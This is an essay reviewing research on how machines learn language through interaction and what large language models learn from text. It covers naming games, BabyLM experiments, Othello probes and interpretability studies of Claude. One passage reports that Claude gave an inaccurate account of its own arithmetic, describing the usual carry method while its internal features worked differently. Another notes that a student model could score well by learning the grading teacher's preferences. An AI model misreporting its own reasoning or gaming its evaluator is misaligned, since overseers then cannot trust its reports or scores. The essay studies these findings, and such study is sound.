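Here are five rounds with three agents and one object.

| Round | Speaker and listener | Word | Result | A's list | B's list | C's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | bova (new) | Fails | bova 0.4 | bova 0.5 | empty |
| 2 | C to A | tiku (new) | Fails | bova 0.4, tiku 0.5 | bova 0.5 | tiku 0.4 |
| 3 | B to A | bova | Succeeds | bova 0.5, tiku 0.4 | bova 0.6 | tiku 0.4 |
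| 4 | B to C | bova | Fails | bova 0.5, tiku 0.4 | bova 0.5 | bova 0.5, tiku 0.4 |
| 5 | C to A | bova | Succeeds | bova 0.6, tiku 0.3 | bova 0.5 | bova 0.6, tiku 0.3 |

All three agents now prefer "bova", so none of them will say "tiku" again, and it will disappear from A's and C's lists after three more successes each. The outcome doesn't depend on the object, and if C had spoken to A in round 3, the agents could have settled on "tiku". In a larger population, many words appear at first, and then one takes over because a slightly more common word succeeds more often and gains points faster. No agent is in charge or sees any exchanges but its own.

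Steels's naming game is a good model of how a word can come to refer to something through a history of use. However, Steels built the practice of naming into his agents, which treat a sound as a name, take turns, and treat pointing as picking out a whole object. Wittgenstein argued that a learner must already know such things to learn from pointing. The naming game therefore shows how a community that has the practice of naming can agree on names, but not how anyone acquires the practice.

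### Words for wine

In the naming game, every agent starts with the same list of objects, and the agents only have to agree on what to call them. Beuls and Van Eecke describe an experiment in which ten agents also have to form the concepts behind the words. Each agent perceives an object as a set of sensor readings, such as its area, its number of corners and the ratio of its width to its height. One version uses computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, with 20 readings for each shape.

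A word in this experiment goes with a typical value μ, a spread σ and a weight ω for every sensor. The agent computes how well an object with readings x fits the word:

fit = Σ (ω<sub>i</sub> / Σω) × exp(−|x<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>| / σ<sub>i</sub>)

For each sensor, a reading equal to the typical value counts as 1, a reading one spread away as 0.37, and a reading two spreads away as 0.14. The weights determine how much each sensor matters to a word's score for an object. The speaker considers only words that fit its chosen object better than any other object in the scene. It multiplies each word's score for the chosen object by its lead over the next-best object, and picks the word with the highest result. The listener points to the object that fits the word best.

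After a success, both agents add 0.1 to the word's score and shift its typical values towards the object's. They also raise the weights of the sensors that best set the object apart from its neighbours. The scores of rival words fall by at most 0.02, and fall most for those closest in meaning. After a failure, the word's score falls by 0.1.

The agents played a million rounds, about 200,000 each. They succeeded about 90% of the time after the first 50,000 rounds. In a final test on new scenes, they succeeded 99.65% of the time. Each agent's working vocabulary grew to about 90 words and then shrank to about 50.

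The agents understood one another more often than they would have chosen the same word. With the coloured shapes, the listener would have chosen the speaker's word in 94% of the test rounds. When chemical analyses of wine replaced the shapes, this fell to 89%, although the agents still communicated successfully more than 99% of the time.

In the wine version, the word "zapose" depends only on sugar and fits wines with about 12 grams per litre, which is typical of medium-dry wine. The word came to depend on sugar because that helped a listener find the right wine, not because anyone told the agents that sugar mattered. Much like the child's detector for liftable stones, the concept responds to whatever makes a difference in the game. But the researchers chose the sensors and divided each picture into separate objects before any agent saw it.

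### Learning to answer questions

Beuls and Van Eecke describe a second experiment, which moves from single words for objects to sentences. A tutor asks a learner English questions about pictures of coloured shapes, then tells it the right answer. The learner starts with no English, but it already has concepts for colours, materials and sizes, and operations such as finding the objects in a picture, selecting those of one kind, and counting.

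The tutor might ask "How many blocks are there?" and then give the answer, 4. The learner searches for a chain of operations that produces 4 from the picture, perhaps *find the objects, keep the cubes, count them*, and stores the whole question with that chain. When it later hears "How many spheres are there?" with the answer 3, it finds a similar chain with balls in place of cubes. By comparing the two, it gets a pattern with a blank, "How many Xs are there?", and separate entries for "block" and "sphere".

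The search can easily go wrong. If the first picture contains four red things too, *find the objects, keep the red ones, count them* also gives 4. To correct such mistakes, the learner scores its patterns the way the agents score their words. A wrong guess soon leads to wrong answers and loses points, while patterns that work for many questions gain them. After about 25,000 questions, the learner was answering nearly all questions correctly.

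The learner searches for a calculation that leads to the tutor's answer. Beuls and Van Eecke call this search "intention reading", but the learner has no model of the tutor's aims. The learner is a symbolic model like those of the 1970s, except that it learns its grammar by asking and answering questions instead of getting it from an expert. A supporter of symbolic models can therefore accept everything this experiment shows about interaction.

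The stock of operations also makes the task much easier, because the questions in the picture set were generated automatically from programs built out of similar operations, so the learner's operations can always express the right meaning. Beuls and Van Eecke don't expect such simulations to match large language models soon. They present the simulations as evidence that a system can tie its words to what it perceives and to the task it is carrying out.

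### A hundred teachers

Wang, Liang and Manning (2016), in *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, had a program learn language from a human teacher, who can adapt to the learner. They based their computer game, SHRDLURN, on Wittgenstein's example of the builders and named it after Winograd's program SHRDLU. The player sees a row of stacked coloured blocks and a goal arrangement. The program can move the blocks but doesn't know the goal. The player types an instruction in any language, and the program lists the results of the actions the instruction might describe. The player scrolls down to the right one, the blocks change to match it, and the program learns from the choice.

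The program's possible actions are symbolic expressions, such as one for removing the top block from the leftmost stack whose top block is red. It keeps a weight for each pairing of a word or phrase with a piece of an action, such as "remove" with the removing operation. All the weights start at zero, so at first no words are linked to any action. The probability of an action given an instruction is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights that apply. Each time the player chooses a result, the program raises the weights that favor it and lowers the others.

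After learning "remove red", this program took "remove cyan" to mean removing red blocks too, because it had come to associate "remove" with that action. Children tend not to make this mistake. They usually assume that a new word means something they don't already have a word for. Wang and colleagues gave the program a similar assumption, using the kind of reasoning about speakers found in rational speech act theory.

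| | Remove red blocks | Remove cyan blocks | Some other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain program hears "remove red" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Plain program hears "remove cyan" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that a player who wants this action says "remove cyan" | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Revised program hears "remove cyan" | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The third row compares the first two column by column, so 0.43 is 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6). The program then rescales the third row to add up to 1, which gives the last row. It still can't identify cyan blocks as the target, but red ones are no longer its best guess.

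In the working version, the program keeps a running total for each action of how strongly past instructions pointed to it. It marks down actions with high totals and favours actions that players have often wanted. This in effect treats the player as someone who doesn't waste words. Although the method resembles a theory of the speaker's mind, it needs only a tally of earlier exchanges, which would fit Wallis's view well.

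A hundred people recruited online played the game for three dollars each. They completed 50 tasks in about an hour and gave 89 instructions on average. The table shows how often the program's first guess was what the player wanted.

| Program | Ten best players | All players |
|---|---|---|
| Memorises whole instructions | 25.4% | 17.6% |
| Links words to parts of actions | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| Also reasons about the speaker | 52.8% | 33.8% |

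Reasoning about the speaker helped moderately with the best players but hardly at all overall, and it could make results worse with careless players. It assumes that people choose their words consistently, and many don't. The difference between the first two rows is larger. A program that stores whole instructions with whole actions did about half as well as one that can reuse parts of them. This counts against the idea that remembering past exchanges is enough, even in a simple world of coloured blocks.

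The players did much of the learning. One used "the" in each of the first 20 instructions and never in the last 75, and another shortened "Remove the red ones" to "Remove red". One player taught the program Polish, and five invented their own languages. But 22 players never taught it anything, and got through the game by typing things like "how are you" and then scrolling. Ninety instructions is far fewer than the 25,000 questions in the previous experiment, probably in part because the players tried to make themselves understood.

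### Small language models and conversation

All these learners can connect words with something outside language, such as the objects in a scene or the actions they can take. Language models start with only text, so researchers can train some copies by prediction alone, give others some interaction too, and compare the results. Researchers mostly use small models, far weaker than commercial chatbots, because these need little enough computing that they can train many of them. Much of this work is part of the BabyLM challenge, a competition held yearly since 2023 in which participants train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, roughly the scale of what a child hears.

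Supporters of training through interaction may claim that it makes a learner better at conversation, that it improves the learner's grammar, or that a learner can't acquire one of these abilities without it. A study can support one of these claims and count against the others.

In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million words of recorded talk between children and caregivers, in groups of three turns. To test its conversational skill, they gave it a caregiver's utterance and two replies of equal length, the child's actual reply and one from elsewhere in the recordings. The model was right if it gave the actual reply the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. They tested its grammar in the same way with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical.

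They then tried two kinds of further training. In preference training, the model gets pairs of replies, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the better reply more likely than the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reply to a caregiver and gets one of four kinds of score, which include the reply's similarity to a larger model's reply and a larger model's rating of its fluency and relevance.

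| Model | Real reply preferred | Grammar (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from the BabyLM organisers, trained on a wider mix of text | 58.1% | 72.2% |
| Trained on dialogue only | 64.3% | 56.1% |
| With preference training on real children's replies | 68.4% | 55.6% |
| With preference training on replies by a larger model | 64.9% | 55.5% |
| With reinforcement learning (range of the four scores) | 60.6–63.7% | 55.1–56.4% |

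In what Padovani and colleagues describe as a pilot study, training on dialogue made the model better at dialogue but much weaker at grammar than the baseline. Reinforcement learning, which requires the model to respond to someone, didn't help with either. Preference training on recorded replies did help, although the model takes no part in any exchange. This method also trained the model on the same kind of choice as the test, though with different examples. The reinforcement learning was sometimes unstable, and the researchers did not search thoroughly for good settings, so it would be rash to conclude that reinforcement learning can't work.

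In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) trained a student model first by prediction and then by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the student wrote over 331,000 stories from the same fairy-tale opening, and a larger teacher model marked each from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward combined this score with a small bonus for length. After a million words of this interaction, a model first trained on 90 million words scored higher than one trained on 500 million words by prediction alone.

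The saving in data is striking, but the same teacher gave the rewards and measured the improvement, so a student could score well by learning that teacher's preferences. The winning score was also only 2.3 out of 9. The student generated about 20 million words during training, which took 20 hours on one processor, compared with less than 10 for reading 900 million words. The interaction was limited, because the teacher only scored the stories and never replied to them.

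In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a student model trained on 100 million words continues part of a telephone conversation. A teacher rewrites the reply, and preference training then pushes the student towards the teacher's version. Before this training, the student could hardly answer a question. When asked what it liked to do in summer, it began "What's the matter?" and went on to say that it was getting angry.

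Afterwards its replies were more grammatical and superficially more coherent. But human judges who read ten of its conversations with the teacher found none of its contributions appropriate or coherent. They said the same of the teacher's contributions, perhaps because it is hard to talk sensibly with such a partner.

Salhan and colleagues also tested Vygotsky's idea that learners do best with material slightly beyond their current ability. They had a second teacher move from simple to difficult English during training, or from difficult to simple. Neither order made much difference. This was a rather weak version of Vygotsky's idea because the difficulty followed a fixed timetable, whereas Grandad adjusts to what Amara has just said.

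These results suggest that training a small model on replies makes it better at choosing or writing the kind of reply it was trained on, sometimes with much less data than training by prediction would need. They don't yet show that a small model can become a competent conversation partner this way.

### Small language models and grammar

The evidence on grammar is weaker. Mayer Martins and colleagues found that storytelling practice left scores on most standard language tests unchanged, apart from a rise from 30.3% to 33.1% on a test of tracking where things are in a text. One of Salhan and colleagues' versions scored 75.7% on BLiMP, compared with 70.5% for the base model. But scores after the same training ranged from 56% to 76%, depending on the maximum length of text the student could take in, so it's hard to attribute the gain to the teacher. Padovani and colleagues describe another experiment,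 in which a small model earned a reward when a second model could answer a question from its summary of a passage. This changed what the first model wrote but didn't improve its grammar scores.

*CLASS-IT* (Capone, Bondielli and Lenci, 2025) compared training models on two kinds of example exchanges, telephone conversations and questions with explanatory answers. Both are recordings or texts, so this also tests learning from other people's interactions. The examples gave small gains when the researchers trained the models further for a particular task, but no consistent gain otherwise. After that further training, the models tuned only on conversations did worst among those tuned on the examples.

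The most informative study of grammar is by Liu and colleagues, because it separates the kinds of feedback that parents give. A child in a real family gets all of them, and withholding one for years would be unethical. Liu and colleagues trained small models on speech addressed to children. They also built programs from recorded conversations to predict how a caregiver would react to an utterance, and used these predictions as rewards. A grammar checker fitted to children's conversation then judged sentences that the models produced on their own. The figures are the estimated changes in the share of grammatical sentences, for models trained on 1 million or 10 million words.

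| Reward | Example of the feedback | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | Child: "I eat." Adult: "Mommy eats too." | +7.7 points | +6.0 points |
| Clarification request | "What?" | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgement | "Okay" | +1.7 (could be chance) | +1.7 (could be chance) |
| Affective feedback | "That's amazing!" | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | Staying on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

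Adults' reuse of the child's sentence structure probably helps as a reward because adults are more inclined to pick up a well-formed phrase, even when they aren't trying to teach. Staying on topic may do harm as a reward because adults often repeat a child's mistaken sentence in a corrected form. The correction stays close to what the child meant, so the mistake is rewarded. Praise made the models' sentences longer, which gives more room for errors.

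None of the rewards based on caregivers' reactions reliably raised scores on tests like BLiMP. A reward aimed directly at grammatical errors did, so the method can improve them. Perhaps the caregivers' reactions changed which sentences a model tends to produce without teaching it anything new about which sentences are grammatical. Liu and colleagues also point out that these tests cover rather different constructions from those children get wrong. A change in what a learner says might matter a great deal to a child, who hears adults respond to it, but not affect scores on a test that doesn't require the learner to produce sentences.

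The BabyLM competition tested the same idea more widely in 2025, with a separate track for models that learn partly by interacting with another model. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, report that no entry in this track did better than the models in the main 100-million-word track. There were also too few entries to justify a separate competition, so the organisers merged it into the main tracks for 2026, where participants may still use a teacher model. The results are a fair test of whether interaction raises scores when data is limited, but a weak test of conversation, because the scoring relies mainly on grammar, world knowledge and comprehension tasks.

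### Can a learner do without interaction?

A machine can learn a fair amount of grammar without any interaction. Salhan and colleagues' base model, trained only to predict text, scored 70.5% on the BLiMP grammar test, where guessing gives 50%. Mayer Martins and colleagues found that a model trained by prediction alone did slightly better on grammar than the organisers' baseline in Padovani and colleagues' table, whose training included some feedback from a teacher. Some conversational skill also comes from prediction, since the model trained only on transcripts chose the real reply more often than the baseline did, even before any further training.

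In several of these studies, learning through interaction depended on earlier training in word prediction. Mayer Martins and colleagues found that a model trained on 20 million words gained almost nothing from the teacher's marks and mostly learned to write longer stories. The benefit appeared somewhere between 20 million and 50 million words. Salhan and colleagues had trouble sustaining conversations with models trained on fewer than 100 million words, and the effects in Liu and colleagues' study became consistent only from 1 million words.

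This is the reverse of the order that Wallis proposes, but it may be due to how these teachers respond. A student model that writes nonsense gets a mark near zero for every story, so it can't learn which attempts were better. A babbling baby, by contrast, gets a well-formed reply that it can copy. A better test of whether interaction can come first would use a teacher model that treats a beginner's output as generously as Grandad treats "duck".

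The results are also weak evidence about whether children need interaction. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, point out that these models usually go through their training text between three and ten times, whereas a child hears each conversation once. The text may also differ from what a child hears. Only about 10% of the training data for the winning model in 2024 was speech addressed to children, and the rest included educational web pages and synthetic text. If a program learns grammar in these conditions, then interaction isn't necessary for every learner, but we still don't know what a child could learn from hearing 100 million words once with nobody answering.

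### Being understood in few words

In most of the experiments with small language models, the reward measured quality or resemblance to somebody else's reply, but in the naming game a word's score rises when the listener understands it. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of reward to a model already proficient in English, using the picture game in which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students came to call one picture "the ice skater".

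The speaker and the listener are both models that can process images. They see four pictures, and the speaker describes one for the listener to find. Each picture comes up five times, so a game has 20 turns, and both models have the earlier turns in front of them. At each turn the speaker produces four descriptions, and the listener makes a guess for each. Training then works as follows:

1. Among the descriptions that led to a correct guess, take the shortest.
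2. Pair it with every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess.
3. Adjust the speaker's weights so that the shortest successful description becomes more probable than the other one in each pair.

Late in the game, the shortest successful description tends to be an earlier one with the unnecessary words left out, because the listener needs fewer words to find the picture when both models have already used the phrase. This happens even though these steps do not reward the speaker for reusing a phrase. In one game with abstract shapes, the speaker first mentioned a triangular tail and later left it out, and the listener still found the right shape.

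The trained speaker then played with people. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over a game while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. With abstract tangram figures, the messages shortened by 29% and success rose by 27%. By the last appearance of a picture, listeners also responded faster to the trained speaker than to models without this training. Like people in such games, the trained speaker tended to drop small words such as "the" and keep nouns and verbs.

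Both parts of the reward, for success and for brevity, were necessary. When the speaker was rewarded only for success, it was understood even more often, but its messages grew 7% longer during a game. When it was rewarded only for brevity, a simulated listener could do little better than guess.

This is the clearest case here of an artificial learner gaining a conversational skill through exchanges, and the people who followed its conventions had no part in its training. The skill is narrow, involving four pictures at a time, and the exchanges built on what the model had already learned from an enormous amount of text. The skill can also be taught without such exchanges. Vaduguru and colleagues describe earlier work that trained language models on how characters in television scripts refer to the same thing again and again, and those models also formed conventions in repeated naming games.

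## What large language models have learned from text

Wallis thinks large language models learned most of their abilities the way they learned conventions from television scripts, by reading about what people do. In 2024 he suggested that because most written text describes practices, a model can generalise from many descriptions of a practice and then rewrite it to suit the prompt.

### Selecting and rewriting a practice

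Suppose a child in a prompt tells his mother "I'm hungry". On Wallis's view, children often start asking for a meal with these words, so the words evoke the many descriptions of mothers feeding children in the training text. If the prompt also mentions that the child likes cereal, this detail becomes part of the practice of feeding a child, and "You want some cereal?" becomes a likely next line. Wallis rejects the view that the network represents cereal and food internally and uses the connection between them to infer that cereal would help with hunger.

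In October 2026 Wallis restated this in Vygotsky's terms, saying that models do "primitive" thinking, which completes remembered sequences, while educated adults can also think "scientifically", in terms of things and the relations between them. He calls the models' method "glorified auto-complete" but adds that this may be far more useful than it sounds. He takes the phrase from a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, disputed it, arguing that a system can't become really good at predicting the next word unless it understands what people are saying.

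Wallis hasn't said what would prove him wrong, but a model that only completes practices should differ from one that represents things in at least three ways:

1. Nothing inside it that stands for a particular thing, such as Texas or a spider, does the same job in unrelated practices.
2. It doesn't reach answers by steps that pass through such a representation.
3. When someone changes a familiar scenario so that the usual response is wrong, it tends to give the usual response anyway.

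### A board that nobody described

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can alter many squares.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network to predict the next move from 20 million records of random legal Othello games. Each record was only a list of squares, with no information about the board or the colours of the discs. In games it hadn't seen, the network's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers then trained another copy without any games that began on one of the four possible opening squares, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That copy still chose illegal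 moves only 0.02% of the time, so it can't have been replaying memorised games.

To find out how a network predicted moves in a board game, researchers trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to classify each square as black, white or empty from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% when it used the activity of an untrained network. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the activity until the probe classified a disc as the other colour. The network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

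*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the result with a story about a crow that overhears people calling out their moves in a board game. The crow begins to call legal moves itself, and it turns out to be keeping a grid of two kinds of seeds that matches the board. Wallis would say that the crow has learned a practice by listening. It has, but it has also learned to keep track of the board, which the people never described.

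The network does record each disc in a way he should like, by its role for whoever is about to move, much as Pengi kept track of "the bee I'm chasing". *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) describes a follow-up by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who found that a simpler probe works if it looks for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black and white.

Yuan and Søgaard repeated the training with seven kinds of network and the full set of random games. Illegal moves made up less than 0.1% of first choices, but the error rate rose to between 3% and 6% when the networks had to produce two moves in a row. These experiments count against Wallis's suggestion that a language model can play chess by completing a performance without thinking about pieces. They can't show whether a network uses the same representation in different practices, because these networks learned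 only one practice, playing Othello.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such representations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Because a single neuron usually serves many unrelated functions, they trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or rhyming words. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then tested the resulting diagram by changing activity in the original model.

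One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The diagram showed these steps:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention.
2. Features for "capital" activate features that make the model likely to name a capital.
3. Together, the Texas features and the capital features lead to "Austin".

The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that only repeated a familiar sentence about Dallas would not be expected to change its answer this way. The diagram also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine inference with something like remembering.

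Some features are also active in several languages. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features they had labelled as multilingual were active in all three. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it had been prompted in. The replacement worked only at several times the features' normal strength.

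The model also reuses an arithmetic feature when it predicts dates in journal citations, although doing a sum and citing a journal are different practices by any ordinary standard. To add 36 and 59, it relies partly on a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same feature is active in lists of academic references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume, so adding 6 and 9 gives the final 5 of the date. When the researchers swapped in a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

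When the researchers asked the model how it had added two numbers to get 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Some of its features had actually computed that the total was around 92, others had computed that it ended in 5, and the model had combined the two results. Wallis's hypothesis fits the model's explanation, which is what people usually say when asked how they added two numbers, but it doesn't fit the calculation, which used a different method.

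Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture of how the model reached its answer for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Those cases show that a language model can reach an answer through something the text doesn't mention, but not how often it does.

### Words the model doesn't say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes a way to list the words a model is ready to say at any point, including words it never says. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the method finds the pattern of internal activity that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later.

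Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". A pattern for "spider" appears partway through the model's calculation, and replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, similar replacements changed the answer to match the new word in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Replacing the unspoken word took effect earlier in the calculation than replacing the answer did. This suggests that the model used "spider" to find the number, and that the replacement didn't work only because the pattern for "spider" already contained some trace of "8".

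Another experiment tested whether one replacement would work for many questions. Putting "China" in place of "France" should change the answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer followed the replacement in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. The replacement worked most reliably for countries and poorly for numbers. These success rates are modest for a general mechanism, but a model with no shared representation of France should almost never pass this test.

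In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest of these patterns at each position in the text, sparing any word that the model was about to output. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The model could still classify reviews as positive or not, identify grammatical sentences and find answers in a passage almost as well as before.

A smaller test shows the same split. While the model read a Spanish passage, researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

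This looks like Wallis's division between two kinds of thinking. Much of a model's fluent use of language goes on without these unspoken words, but flexible inference depends on them. The experiment would help Wallis if he claimed only that models produce *most* of their text by something like completing practices, although it doesn't show that the fluent part consists of practices. But he claims that models complete practices *instead of* reasoning with representations of things, and Anthropic's models also reason with such representations.

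Wallis could answer that the researchers found words the model is ready to say, not representations of spiders. Being ready to say "spider" is a fact about the model's own activity, like the child's token for carrying a block. Vygotsky similarly thought that people's talk with others turns into silent "inner speech" in which they think. Wallis's answer would describe the result fairly but concede the point at issue, because the unspoken word does what a symbol for a thing is supposed to do. It leads the model to facts about spiders, and replacing it with "ant" leads the model to facts about ants.

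### Facts that stay apart

The best evidence for Wallis comes from experiments in which researchers control everything a model reads. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a home town, an employer, a friend and an enemy. They trained small language models on short biographies until the models could answer about 97% of questions about a single fact. Then they asked two-step questions, such as when someone's friend was born, and the models had to answer without writing down the friend's name.

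For some of the people, the training text also included sentences that combined two facts, with or without naming the friend who linked them. The researchers gave the models practice questions about most of these people, then tested the models on the rest and on people who had appeared only in plain biographies.

| Extra training text about some of the people | Two-step questions about those people | Two-step questions about everyone else |
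|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 1% |
| Combined facts, with the friend named | 2% | 2% |
| Combined facts, without the friend's name | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, in sentences and as database-style records | 76% | 1% |

The last column matches what Wallis would predict. A model that had learned how to find the birthday of a person's friend could do it for anyone whose facts it had learned, but these models could do it only for people who had already appeared in combined sentences. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations with particular people, not a reusable way of combining facts.

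Their models have at most 774 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards, but bigger models also struggle. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Every model could complete "[Name] was born in the year of" at least 99% of the time. When the answer depended on an intermediate person whom the prompt didn't ask for, most did little better than guess. Only the largest models reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage.

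Commercial models may do better on the Dallas and Texas question partly because many documents mention Dallas, Texas and Austin together. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether facts that naturally occur near one another can substitute for sentences that combine them. Exposure can't be the whole explanation, because replacing Texas changed Claude's answer, so Claude was using the intermediate step. The ability to infer silently through an intermediate thing, such as Texas, seems to develop late in training and unevenly. Wallis's description is close to the truth for small models.

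These questions all become much easier when the model is allowed to write down the friend's name first, because each then becomes two one-step questions. This matters for Wallis's best reply.

### Changing a familiar task

Several tests of models' outputs also seem to support him. Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message, but GPT-4 got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A year later they gave the same task to o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still ranged from about 47% on the least likely messages to 92% on the most likely.

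In *GSM-Symbolic*, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for one small model and by 17.5 points for an early version of o1.

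Wallis has a good explanation for this. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a model that has learned how such problems go will find a use for the irrelevant five. Children do the same thing. In about 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them worked out an age from the numbers, though they knew what sheep, goats and captains are. Failure on an altered scenario therefore shows that the model or the child has applied a familiar practice where it doesn't belong. It is weak evidence about whether either can represent things.

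### Implied meaning

If models have learned practices, they should be good at working out what people mean from how exchanges usually go. Laura Ruis and colleagues (2022) tested this by giving models short exchanges, such as "Did you leave fingerprints?" and "I wore gloves", and asking whether the reply meant yes or no. Most kinds of model did little better than chance, including the largest ones trained only to predict text. Models that developers had also trained on example instructions did much better, and GPT-4, when prompted to reason step by step, roughly matched the average person's accuracy of 86%.

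*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) found that models have some skill at understanding implied meaning before any post-training, although other evidence suggests that the skill comes mainly from post-training. Models explained in their own words what a speaker meant, and another model compared their answers with reference explanations that people had checked. The skill grew with the size of the model and the amount of training text, and training on example dialogues and on preferences between replies improved it further. A model that has only read text may therefore understand fairly well what a speaker means by "I wore gloves" but be bad at answering yes-or-no questions about it.

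The survey *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) still described models' grasp of pragmatics as limited, though it relied on studies from 2022 to 2024. One of these, by Jennifer Hu and colleagues (2023), compared models with people on seven kinds of non-literal language. The best models came close to people overall but tended to struggle when the meaning depends on someone breaking a social expectation, as in some jokes. This is a problem for Wallis's view, because a store of practices should enable a model to know what people normally do and notice when they don't.

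The models' successes don't favour his account over rival ones either. A model could learn from crime stories that people who say they wore gloves are denying something, or it could work out that gloves prevent fingerprints. To find out which it did, researchers would have to look inside the model, as they did with the spider.

### Where will Sally look?

Michal Kosinski (2024) gave language models 40 false-belief tasks like the story of Sally and her marble. Each came in eight versions, some of which removed the false belief, and a model passed a task only if it got all eight right. Models from before 2022 passed none. The GPT-3 version of November 2022 passed 20%, and the GPT-4 version of June 2023 passed 75%, about the same share as six-year-olds.

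Tomer Ullman (2023) showed that such results were fragile in an earlier model, GPT-3.5. In a standard task, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe it held chocolate. Wallis's hypothesis would lead one to expect this kind of failure, since the model continued the usual story.

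Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues (2024) then examined why models fail on Ullman's versions. When they spelled out in the story that someone who looks at a transparent bag recognises what is in it, the models performed about as well as on the original tasks. The models seem to have had trouble with what transparency lets people see, not with keeping track of Sam's belief. Wallis could attribute this trouble to missing experience, as he does with the taste of glue.

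In the same year, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and hints, but did badly on stories in which someone says something tactless without realizing it. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 had made the right inference but tended not to give it as a definite answer.

A model could pass the standard task by using the rule that people look for things where they left them. Wallis thinks that people, too, mostly predict what comes next without reading minds, so high scores are compatible with his view. Wentao Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that they could use a probe to tell from a model's internal activity whether a character in a story held a true or a false belief, and that changing this activity altered the model's performance on the tests. This is more of a problem for Wallis, because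 a rule about where people look wouldn't require a separate record of each character's belief.

### Old failures and new mathematics

The failures that Wallis blames on missing experience and missing "cognitive tools" are old. He writes that models were "at one point" bad at long addition. The advice to put glue on pizza dates from May 2024, when Google's search summaries repeated a joke posted on Reddit about eleven years earlier. That error had more to do with the practice of joking than with the taste of glue.

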